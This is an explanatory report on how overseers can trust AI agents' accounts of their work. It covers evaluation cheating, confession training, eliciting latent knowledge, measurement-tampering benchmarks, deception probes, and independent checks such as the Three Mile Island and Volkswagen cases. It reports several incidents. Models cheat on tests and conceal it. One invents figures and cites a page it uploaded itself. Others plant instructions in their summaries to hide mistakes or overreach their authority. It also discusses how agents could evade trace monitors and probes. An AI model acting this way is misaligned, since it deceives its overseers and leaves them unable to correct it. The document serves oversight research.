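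AISI could compare the models' answers only with the attempts it knew about. If models are less likely to admit the attempts that are hardest to detect, the true disclosure rate is lower than the one AISI measured. On the other hand, the rules of a hacking test may be unusually confusing. The models had to break into some systems and leave others alone, and that distinction is easier to misread than an instruction to run every test before a release. AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations, but its results on self-reports come from the cyber tasks.

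Misunderstanding is less likely to explain another AISI finding, reported by the news site Forkast. GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out a strategy in its summaries for users while describing the same strategy as cheating in its reasoning trace.

### Single incidents

AISI's figures are out of a known number of runs, so they show how often a behavior occurred in those runs. Most of what the public knows about dishonest reports comes from individual cases, which show that such reports can happen but not how often.

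OpenAI published six such cases on 16 September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. In one, a model was asked routine questions about earnings in a California county. It could not find the figures, so it made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Someone who saw only the answer would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

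Checking a cited source doesn't always help. Another agent had to name lakes larger than 5 million square meters and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A reader who followed the link would have found a page that supported the answer only because the agent had written the page.

A further case is the notes a model writes for its own use. When a long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, the model writes a summary and continues from that instead of the full history. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model added instructions in these summaries to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*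 (Martin, 2026) adds that some of the notes included instructions to hide mismatches between versions of the model's source material.

If the release agent worked this way, a mistake on Monday could lead to a false statement in Friday's report, even though nothing in Friday's work gave the agent a reason to lie. The approver would see neither the mistake nor the instruction, but an engineer who opened the summary would find the plan stated plainly. As with Sol's reasoning traces, the model was more candid in the summary than in what it wrote for its users.

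OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, had added unauthorized instructions. Without the total number of summaries, we can't calculate how common this was.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* quotes the company's criteria, which favor cases that give useful evidence about how misalignment arises and where safeguards succeed or fail, including new ways of acting without authorization. A frequent but unremarkable fault might not qualify. All six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs, so they are weak evidence about the models customers receive.

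METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected a larger set of incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions.

| Source | Incidents | How they reached the catalogue |
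|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases in a quick review, having found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating |
| Anthropic's system cards (its published reports on new models) | 21 | Anthropic described them in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI described them in enough detail |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

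METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its job) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done). In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent did some of both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

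Readers cannot use the catalogue to rank the companies, because almost half the incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, and a developer that published nothing would have contributed no public cases. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each tier of severity, and seven of the incidents came from that model.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a sizable one from an active company investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and companies have since built stronger models.

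METR found that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks in order to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. For someone approving a release, an agent that falsely reports that a check passed is therefore a more immediate concern than one that seeks long-term power.

### Why the number of known cases is hard to interpret

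None of the 44 agents in METR's catalogue erased the evidence effectively, but an agent that had done so would probably not be in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the capability results it publishes. Its staff review the transcripts by hand, which makes the claim more credible, but they would not know about any cheating they had missed.

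The number of known incidents is the true number multiplied by the share that people detect. A company that knows of ten incidents may have had about 11 if it detects 90% of them, or 100 if it detects 10%, and it cannot tell which from the ten incidents alone.

Someone has to estimate the detection rate separately. AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to see how many it missed. This is a sensible check, but the monitor may do much worse on cheating that people also miss, so AISI treats the rates of cheating it reports as lower bounds.

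Selection can also make agents look worse than they are. METR's evaluations include very hard tasks, where agents have more reason to cheat, and METR kept the most interesting cases. The catalogue may therefore contain too few incidents and also make the typical incident look more serious than it is.

A falling count of visible faults is as hard to interpret as a low one. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) was somewhat reassured by the model's visible faults because OpenAI had detected and reported them. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

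The concern that few detected faults can also be a bad sign is testable. When monitors find fewer faults in a new model, the model may be behaving better or the monitors may be missing more. A company can check by planting known misconduct in the model's records. If the monitors still find nearly all of it, the drop in natural faults is good news. If they now miss much of it, the drop means little. The test reveals little about kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of, because nobody can plant them.

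### The case for reading reasoning traces

A model also writes its reasoning trace, but for a different purpose than a report. The release agent writes its trace to work out what to do next rather than to tell somebody what it did.

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces. To work through a long series of steps that depend on one another, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. METR obtained information about the design of each company's most capable model and concluded that none of them could do long chains of serial reasoning without a written trace. It also tested the models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. An agent with a complicated plan to deceive its overseer would therefore probably have to write the plan down.

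Reasoning traces are also more useful if developers have not trained them to please a reader. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR had to rely on the companies' statements for this, but its information about the models' design did not depend on anything a model wrote.

A trace could still mislead if a model could write one thing while working out another. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI tested a simpler version of this ability in 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models had to solve problems while following an instruction about how to write their reasoning. Their success rates ranged from about 0.1% to 15.4%. If attempts succeeded independently, a model with a 15.4% success rate would have about a 2% chance of controlling two traces in a row.

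These results concern models that received an instruction, and further training might make them better at following it. METR has published separate research on the extent of models' latent ability to control what appears in their reasoning. A model also needs much less control to leave something out than to write a convincing false account, because it may act without writing about the action.

### When the trace is silent

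AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the action that AISI classified as cheating. In other runs, a model's trace discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step anyway. A monitor that reads traces can catch these cases, but AISI concludes that reading traces is not enough on its own.

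AISI and METR disagree less than they seem to, because METR's argument applies to work too complicated for a model to do without writing, while many shortcuts take a single step and need no plan. If the release agent skips a slow test and marks it as passed, its trace may contain nothing about the decision. A clean trace is therefore fairly good evidence against a long, intricate scheme, but weak evidence that the agent ran every test.

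Outside evaluators may not be able to see the trace either. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of its study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

Overseers can also make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence by using them for training. Suppose engineers read in a trace that the agent plans to skip a test, and they penalize such plans in training. The agent can avoid the penalty by running the test or by skipping it without mentioning this in the trace. The penalty depends only on what the trace contains, so it favors both changes equally. Lang and colleagues' argument applies here, with the trace as part of what the evaluator observes.

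METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought among the practices that helped reveal GPT-5.6 Sol's faults. The drawback is that engineers who see a bad plan in a trace have to correct the agent using other evidence, such as the test server's log, or leave the plan uncorrected.

### A decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader of a model's traces can tell when the model misbehaves. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

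US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September about reports that the company's changes had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception." OpenAI's statement supports the complaint about auditing, but the company reports the opposite on deception. Its system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol.

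METR had described this situation in June. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of serious misconduct in one model but only 40% in the next, because the second model's traces reveal less. If the two models behave identically, the second will receive half as many flags, so the number of flags alone can't show whether behavior has improved or become harder to detect. Nothing shows that this explains Astra's figures. OpenAI attributes them to changes in its training data and in how it graded the model, and a monitor can also read an agent's actions, which stay visible when the trace reveals little.

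OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, limits what its alignment evaluations show. An agent that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would be flagged less often in the simulation but would commit no fewer faults in its actual work. To tell these explanations apart, engineers would need to measure how much planted misconduct the monitor still catches in Astra's records, or look for evidence in the model's internal states.

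### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to make self-reports more honest. In late 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answers with a "confession," a separate assessment of how honest the answer had been. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI is training models to 'confess' when they lie*, the researchers rewarded each confession only for being truthful. A model that had cheated could still earn the full reward for its confession by admitting it.

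This rewards the report separately from the work. In Crawford and Sobel's model, it would set the agent's bias b to zero if the company could always recognize the truth.

OpenAI reported that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to admit it. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it failed to admit about one violation in nine, but if it misbehaved in only 10%, it failed to admit nearly half. AISI later found that OpenAI's models did not reliably admit to cheating, but this tests the method only if OpenAI had trained those models in the same way.

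The main objection is that the grader, the person or program that decides whether a confession is truthful, may not see every fault. Suppose the release agent skips the payment test and the grader can see this in the log. A confession then scores well if it mentions the skipped test and badly if it doesn't. Now suppose the agent also guessed a setting it should have looked up, and the log doesn't show this. A confession that omits the guess looks complete and gets the full reward. Admitting the guess wouldn't increase the reward, and may reduce it if the grader thinks the agent invented the fault.

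Training can reward only the confessions that a grader can recognize. An agent that confessed everything would score the same as, or slightly worse than, one that confessed only what the grader could discover. But the approver most needs confessions of the faults that only the agent can see.

A model trained to admit faults that the grader can check might still learn to admit faults that the grader can't check. Reporting every fault may be easier to learn than reporting selectively, because selective reporting requires the model to predict what the grader will find. Researchers can test this by hiding part of the log from the grader during training and later counting how often the model admits to faults in the hidden part. They can run this test only for faults that they know about themselves.

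If the approver blocks every release whose agent confesses to a fault, and the company later trains the agent on her approvals, confessing will again lower the agent's reward. The company could prevent this by keeping confessions from affecting the reward for the release, but the approver would still have to act on what the agent confesses.

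## Latent knowledge and measurement tampering

When developers train a model to confess, they can reward only the confessions that a grader can recognize as true. The same limit applies whenever they train a model to answer questions that people cannot answer themselves, even if the model has the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not necessarily report.

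### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes in video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system searches through many sequences for one whose forecast video looks good to people.

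People often cannot follow a plan's actions, so they judge it by its video. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief swap it for a convincing fake. If the two videos look the same, nothing in the search favors the safe plan.

The predictor has to take the fake into account to forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Its calculations therefore contain the information that people lack. The developers could add a reporter, a second part of the model that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answered truthfully, people could reject the bad plan without understanding how it worked.

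The overseers could also install more cameras. Christiano and his coauthors think independent sensors are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

### Two reporters with the same answers

The developers have to train the reporter on cases where people know the truth, and this is where the difficulty arises:

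1. People collect cases that they can label with confidence. In some, the diamond stays safe. In others, a thief takes it in full view or tampers with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice.
2. Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.
3. One reporter that would match them is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag." The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the right description.
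4. Another is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.
5. In every case that people label correctly, what they believe is also true. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have the same training error.
6. They differ only when a person would be fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

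| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The thief tampers clumsily with the camera | Yes | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Labeling mistakes can favor the human simulator. If people mislabel two cases in 100, the direct translator disagrees with those two labels, while the human simulator can match all 100. Even with perfect labels, nobody knows which reporter training would produce. Lang and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in human feedback, where several goals fit the same choices.

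Researchers still use this distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Developers would still need to find out whether the model had learned to satisfy an evaluator who knows the truth or only one who is harder to fool.

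### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and his coauthors test ideas by having one side propose a training method and the other describe a possible situation in which it fails. They want a method that works however the model reasons, so one coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal.

One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator uses one of them, while a viewer considers three others and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets the answer wrong, but the direct translator gets it right, so the operator's labels favor the translator.

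The counterexample is a human simulator that reasons more thoroughly than the viewer. It checks all 100 weaknesses, so it matches the operator's labels too, but it reasons only with ideas that people have. If the AI system later finds a plan that depends on physics nobody understands, this reporter will report that the diamond is safe, although the predictor has information showing that it isn't. The operator could never have included such a case in the training data. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but some of what the predictor learns might take far more computation to explain than to use.

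Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. The developers would choose the reporter with the lowest value of

training error + λ × complexity,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Both reporters have the same training error, so the simpler one wins. A human simulator needs a full model of how people reason about the world, whereas a direct translator needs only rules for converting a few concepts. If the simulator has a complexity of 100 and the translator has a complexity of 20, the penalty selects the translator.

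This advantage can disappear as the predictor grows. The simulator's complexity depends on how people think, so it stays at 100. The translator's complexity depends on how differently the predictor represents the world from the way we do. If the predictor represents the room as a vast number of atoms, the rules for finding a diamond among them might have a complexity of 150. The penalty would then select the simulator, and the training error would not reveal the change.

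Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computing time was more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason again from the video. They described a way this could also fail, but could not rule out a version that works.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Training might produce an honest reporter without any special effort, because translating the predictor's latent knowledge may be the most natural way to answer. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

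### A narrower problem

Measurement tampering means making measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, argue that detecting it may be notably easier than getting a model to reveal everything it knows. For example, if an AI system runs a power plant, the meters show whether the plant is generating electricity unless they have been tampered with. The overseer therefore only needs to learn from the model whether the readings are genuine.

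This approach works only for outcomes that people can measure soon after the system acts. For example, it would not reveal whether a research agent was holding back its best ideas if nobody could judge the work until the project was finished.

Roger and his coauthors at Redwood Research built four datasets to test detection methods. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true outcome that the detector does not see during training. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted examples but may not in the untrusted ones. An example in which every measurement is positive is called a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

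| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program runs | The vault's reported shine, hardness and contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story will meet its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions |
| Text properties | Whether a passage meets the last condition in a list of editing instructions | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference |
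| Function correctness | Whether a short program does what its description requires | The results of its test cases |

The last dataset is closest to the release approver's problem. One program should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it is a fake positive.

The researchers started with language models that they had trained to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn each one into a detector of the true outcome, without using any true labels from the untrusted examples. They scored a detector f by how often it ranked a real positive above a fake one:

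Real vs Fake AUROC = P(f(real positive) > f(fake positive)).

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers also trained detectors on the true labels to show what was achievable.

On the diamond data, four methods beat simple baselines, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to the detector trained on true labels. On the stories and the text properties, the best method on each beat the baselines but fell short of that detector. No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

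These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models today. The researchers built the tampering into the data by writing program templates and story prompts. No model learned to tamper, and none had an incentive to evade the detectors. The scores therefore give little evidence about how the detectors would perform on a system rewarded in training for fooling its overseers.

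### What failed tampering leaves behind

In an appendix, Roger and colleagues give an informal argument that tampering has a structure that detectors could use. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond, and a system that loses it tries to fake both videos. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other, then out of 100 losses:

- both cameras show a diamond in 81;
- the cameras disagree in 18;
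- both show an empty vault in 1.

The 18 disagreements are clear signs of interference, because when an honest plan fails, the diamond is gone and both cameras show this. Engineers can use the disagreements to train a detector on the predictor's internal calculations. If the 81 successful attempts look similar to the disagreements inside the predictor, the detector will flag them too. Roger and his coauthors tried a version of this method, which did best of all on the generated stories.

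They also consider why measurements agree. In the trusted examples, every measurement is positive because the diamond is there. The predictor may infer the diamond's presence once and use that result to forecast all three readings. When the diamond is gone and the readings are fake, it has to compute the same forecasts another way. A tool that identified the usual calculation might detect that it no longer explains why the readings agree.

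The argument from failed attempts breaks down if tampering almost never fails. If tampering succeeded 99.9% of the time on each camera, the cameras would disagree in only about two losses out of 1,000. If one action fooled both cameras together, they might never disagree.

Using disagreement between measurements to detect tampering also fails if measurements often disagree for innocent reasons. A faulty program usually passes some tests and fails others without any tampering, so the release approver could conclude from mixed results only that the program has a fault. Attacks by outsiders are also a problem, because if a burglar attacks the cameras and the AI system protects them, the predictor's calculations may contain the same signs of attempted tampering as they would if the attack had succeeded.

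The argument about agreement holds only if the predictor reasons about the diamond in much the same way in easy and difficult cases. If it uses a different method for difficult cases, it won't do the usual calculation even when the diamond is safe.

The benchmark results only weakly support this reasoning. No method beat the baselines on function correctness, where failed tampering leaves no distinctive evidence. But the models were also poor at predicting the test results, which could equally explain why no method did better. Failed tampering also leaves no distinctive evidence in the text-properties data, yet the method designed to use such evidence still beat the baselines there.

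### Reading beliefs from activations

As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognize a pattern in these numbers, such as one that occurs when the model writes something false. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even though the model's written answers were wrong.

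To test a lie detector, researchers need to know when a model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Training a model to say something false does not provide such examples, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the words without any belief at all.

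At AISI, Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to solve this problem in *Did you lie?* (2026). They trained 13 models to hide a belief or behavior and checked that each model's reasoning trace revealed what the model was hiding. One model believed the user was a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used feminine forms. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender, although it had written in its reasoning trace that it knew.

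The researchers compared these trained lies with lies they had instructed 31 models to tell about trivia. They used only trivia questions that a model answered correctly when not asked to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies (median) | Trained lies (median) |
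|---|---|---|
| Three that use activations or the probabilities of the model's answers | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 |
| A judge that reads the reasoning trace | Not in this range comparison | 0.82 |

The judge had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose traces revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is partly circular, because researchers need some other way to detect a lie to prove that a model is lying. They therefore cannot build a test from lies that no method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

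They also found an error in the code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to set the detection threshold in an influential 2025 study. The study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Newer probes have done much better. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations. In nearly all of these, a reader could tell from the conversation or common knowledge whether the final answer was false. It then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text alone.

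| Test | Evidence for what the model believed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | It gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then changed it after a hint | Close to 1 for the best probes on most larger models |
| Politically sensitive questions put to Chinese models | Another company's model judged which answers were false | At least 0.98, except on the smallest model |
| Denials of a hidden goal | Researchers had trained the goal into the model and checked its reasoning traces | 0.904 to 0.997 on five models, and 0.63, 0.81 and 0.83 on the other three |

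The evidence is weakest for the political questions, because a false answer does not show that the model knew it was false. The hidden-goal test is the most relevant to the vault. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one had it. The researchers removed the reasoning traces so that the conversations had the same structure, and a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A human simulator with access only to the conversations could not have done this.

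The result is encouraging because the probe learned from cases people could label and then worked on cases they could not. But people readily understand what a hidden goal is, and Christiano and his coauthors were also worried about facts for which people lack the concepts. It is hard to build a test from such facts.

Probes may not have been necessary for the hidden goals. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. The new results are hard to compare directly with AISI's because AISI reported balanced accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on a chosen threshold.

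The model with the score of 0.63 had learned to do badly on math questions asked in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe worked correctly and that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. The score rose to 0.93 after they added an example of the behavior to the conversation. A second method of interpreting activations supported their explanation. Without such evidence, researchers could excuse any failed detection by saying that the model didn't believe its answer was false.

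A model's beliefs may also depend on the role it is playing. The researchers trained one model to recommend a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. A probe on this model caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to those customers, while flagging 2% of honest ones. When the user had a free account, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, perhaps because the model did not then believe it had the goal. An overseer who tested the model only with a free account could miss the problem.

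Probes can also monitor agents at work. In simulated office and coding tasks, the researchers told some agents to pursue a secret side task. Their best probe identified steps toward it with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Training on varied data also seems to make probes more reliable. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes trained on a narrow range of text were fragile, but probes trained on varied writing styles averaged about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles.

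Even a good probe can produce many false alarms. Suppose the release agent lies in 1% of its reports, and a probe catches 94% of lies but also flags 2% of honest reports. Out of 10,000 reports, it would flag 94 lies and 198 honest reports, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could still help the approver decide which releases to examine, since they would narrow 10,000 reports to 292.

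### Can training change what a probe sees?

A channel is independent if the system can influence its content only by changing the facts the channel measures. Activations are not independent in this sense, because the system produces them. But they have an advantage over the report that the release agent writes for the approver, because the agent does not produce its activations for anyone to read. Whether this advantage lasts depends on how developers use the probe.

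Penalizing the agent whenever a probe detects a lie carries the same risk as penalizing bad plans in its reasoning trace. The agent might become honest, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detects its lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models trained against such monitors learned to evade them. It also cites work that prevented this by limiting how far training could move the model from its original behavior, or by adjusting the weight of the penalty.

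Their own method uses the probe less directly, to flag suspicious answers for a careful evaluator, while a cheaper evaluator judges the rest. In their simulation, the cheaper evaluator preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and the careful one preferred a detected lie about 12% of the time. The researchers knew which answers were false because each question came with the relevant facts.

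Before training, researchers set the probe to catch 99% of lies. After training, undetected lies still made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. One likely reason is that the cheaper evaluator had rewarded the few lies the probe missed.

The trained models could not have caused this by changing their activations, because the probe read the original model's activations as it processed the new answers. Training could affect the result only by changing the text. Probing an unchanged copy therefore gives some protection, but it cannot reveal a belief the system acquired later unless the text contains evidence of it. The probe also produced too many false alarms to be practical when its training data differed too much from the answers it was applied to.

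Engineers could keep one probe out of training and regularly check how many known lies it catches. This would show whether the probe was getting worse. But the check might overstate how well the probe works, because the easiest lies to plant are those that engineers instruct a model to tell, and AISI found that detectors did much better on these than on lies that models had learned in training.

A probe also cannot reveal a mistake that the model itself hasn't noticed. If the release agent skipped the payment test and knows it, a probe might detect the false statement in its report. But if the agent ran the test on an old copy of the customer database and wrongly believes that the payment page works, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong.

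## Independent data channels

A fault the release agent missed can still show up in records the agent does not write. If customers' payments fail after a release, the company's bank will record fewer completed payments, whether or not the agent detected or reported the fault.

### Tracing the paths from an event

To judge whether a channel is independent, an overseer can draw the paths by which news of an event reaches her. Two paths for failed payments are:

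- payments fail → bank's records → approver
- payments fail → test server → agent's report → approver

The agent is on the second path, so it can change what arrives. She also has to look for ways the agent can influence a path it isn't on. For example, if the agent chooses which tests the server runs, it affects the results even when the server sends them straight to her.

The agent can also change the bank's records by fixing or breaking the payment page. The channel still counts as independent, because the agent can change the records only by changing the facts. With e for the event, a for everything else the agent does and m for the reading, independence means

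P(m | do(e), do(a)) = P(m | do(e)),

where "do" means that somebody sets the value rather than just observing it. Once the event is fixed, nothing else the agent does changes the probability of any reading. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, mention a formal relative of such drawings, the causal influence diagram, which researchers use to find out whether a system has an incentive to tamper.

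Independence does not guarantee accuracy. A broken thermometer that always shows 20 degrees is independent of the agent, but it is useless.

Copying a channel does not create an independent one. If the company sends the agent's report to another manager, the two managers will agree because they read the same words.

### Three Mile Island: measuring the command

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979. It was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it, and the core overheated.

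The operators did not know that the valve was open. IChemE's *Three Mile Island Incident Summary*, from a professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes. The control room had a signal for the command to close the valve, which the summary calls an inadequate proxy. The command led to two separate paths:

- command → valve → flow of steam and water
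- command → indicator → operators

The indicator did not sense the valve's position, so the operators saw the same reading whether the valve had closed or stuck open. Nobody had tampered with anything. The operators also had no instrument for the water level in the core. As the NRC explains, they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected vessel. That level was high, so they assumed water covered the core.

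After the accident, the regulator required plants to show the positions of these valves in the control room. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, studied microphone-like sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe and pick up the noise of steam passing through. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports that, in tests on six types of valve, the noise was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than shut.

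These sensors work because they measure something that happens after the point where the valve can fail. Like the indicator at Three Mile Island, a log entry for an agent's command to install a new version shows only that the command was sent, even if the agent cannot edit the entry. To learn whether the installation worked, the approver needs a reading from the website itself, such as the version it is now running.

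### Volkswagen: measuring in the wrong place

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during those tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, city streets and hills. Two of the cars had emitted less than the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in a California state laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. Before the tests, the researchers had scanned all three cars' computers for fault codes and found none. Their report did not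 name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars.

A data channel can be independent for one fact but not for another. The laboratory's instruments were accurate and the cars could not alter them, so the laboratory was an independent channel for emissions during the test. But regulators wanted to know about emissions in normal driving, and the laboratory was not independent for those, because the cars' software could lower the laboratory reading without lowering emissions on the road.

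*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers had to test cars after production and that the EPA ran its own checks on a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither program indicated a problem. The EPA's laboratory was a separate institution, but its checks added little independent evidence because Volkswagen's software could respond to both tests in the same way.

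Road measurements could also mislead if they covered too few conditions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers, one of the Volkswagens averaged six times the emissions limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches in cruise control. The equivalent of a road test for an AI agent is to measure its behavior during normal work, across the range of jobs it does.

The road data showed that emissions were too high, but not why. Volkswagen initially blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. It admitted to the defeat device only after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. An overseer who finds a discrepancy may likewise need the authority to make a developer explain it.

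### Channels for AI agents

Four kinds of channel can bypass an AI agent's own account of its work.

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from infrastructure the agent cannot edit | Commands, times and connections to other machines | Whether the commands worked, and anything done on machines without a recorder |
| Records held by third parties | Effects on customers, banks, suppliers or victims | Anything that did not affect them |
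| Direct measurement of outcomes | Whether the product works | How the agent did the work, and faults that have not yet caused harm |
| Public traces | Behavior that users share or that reaches the open internet | Private conversations and systems that run locally |

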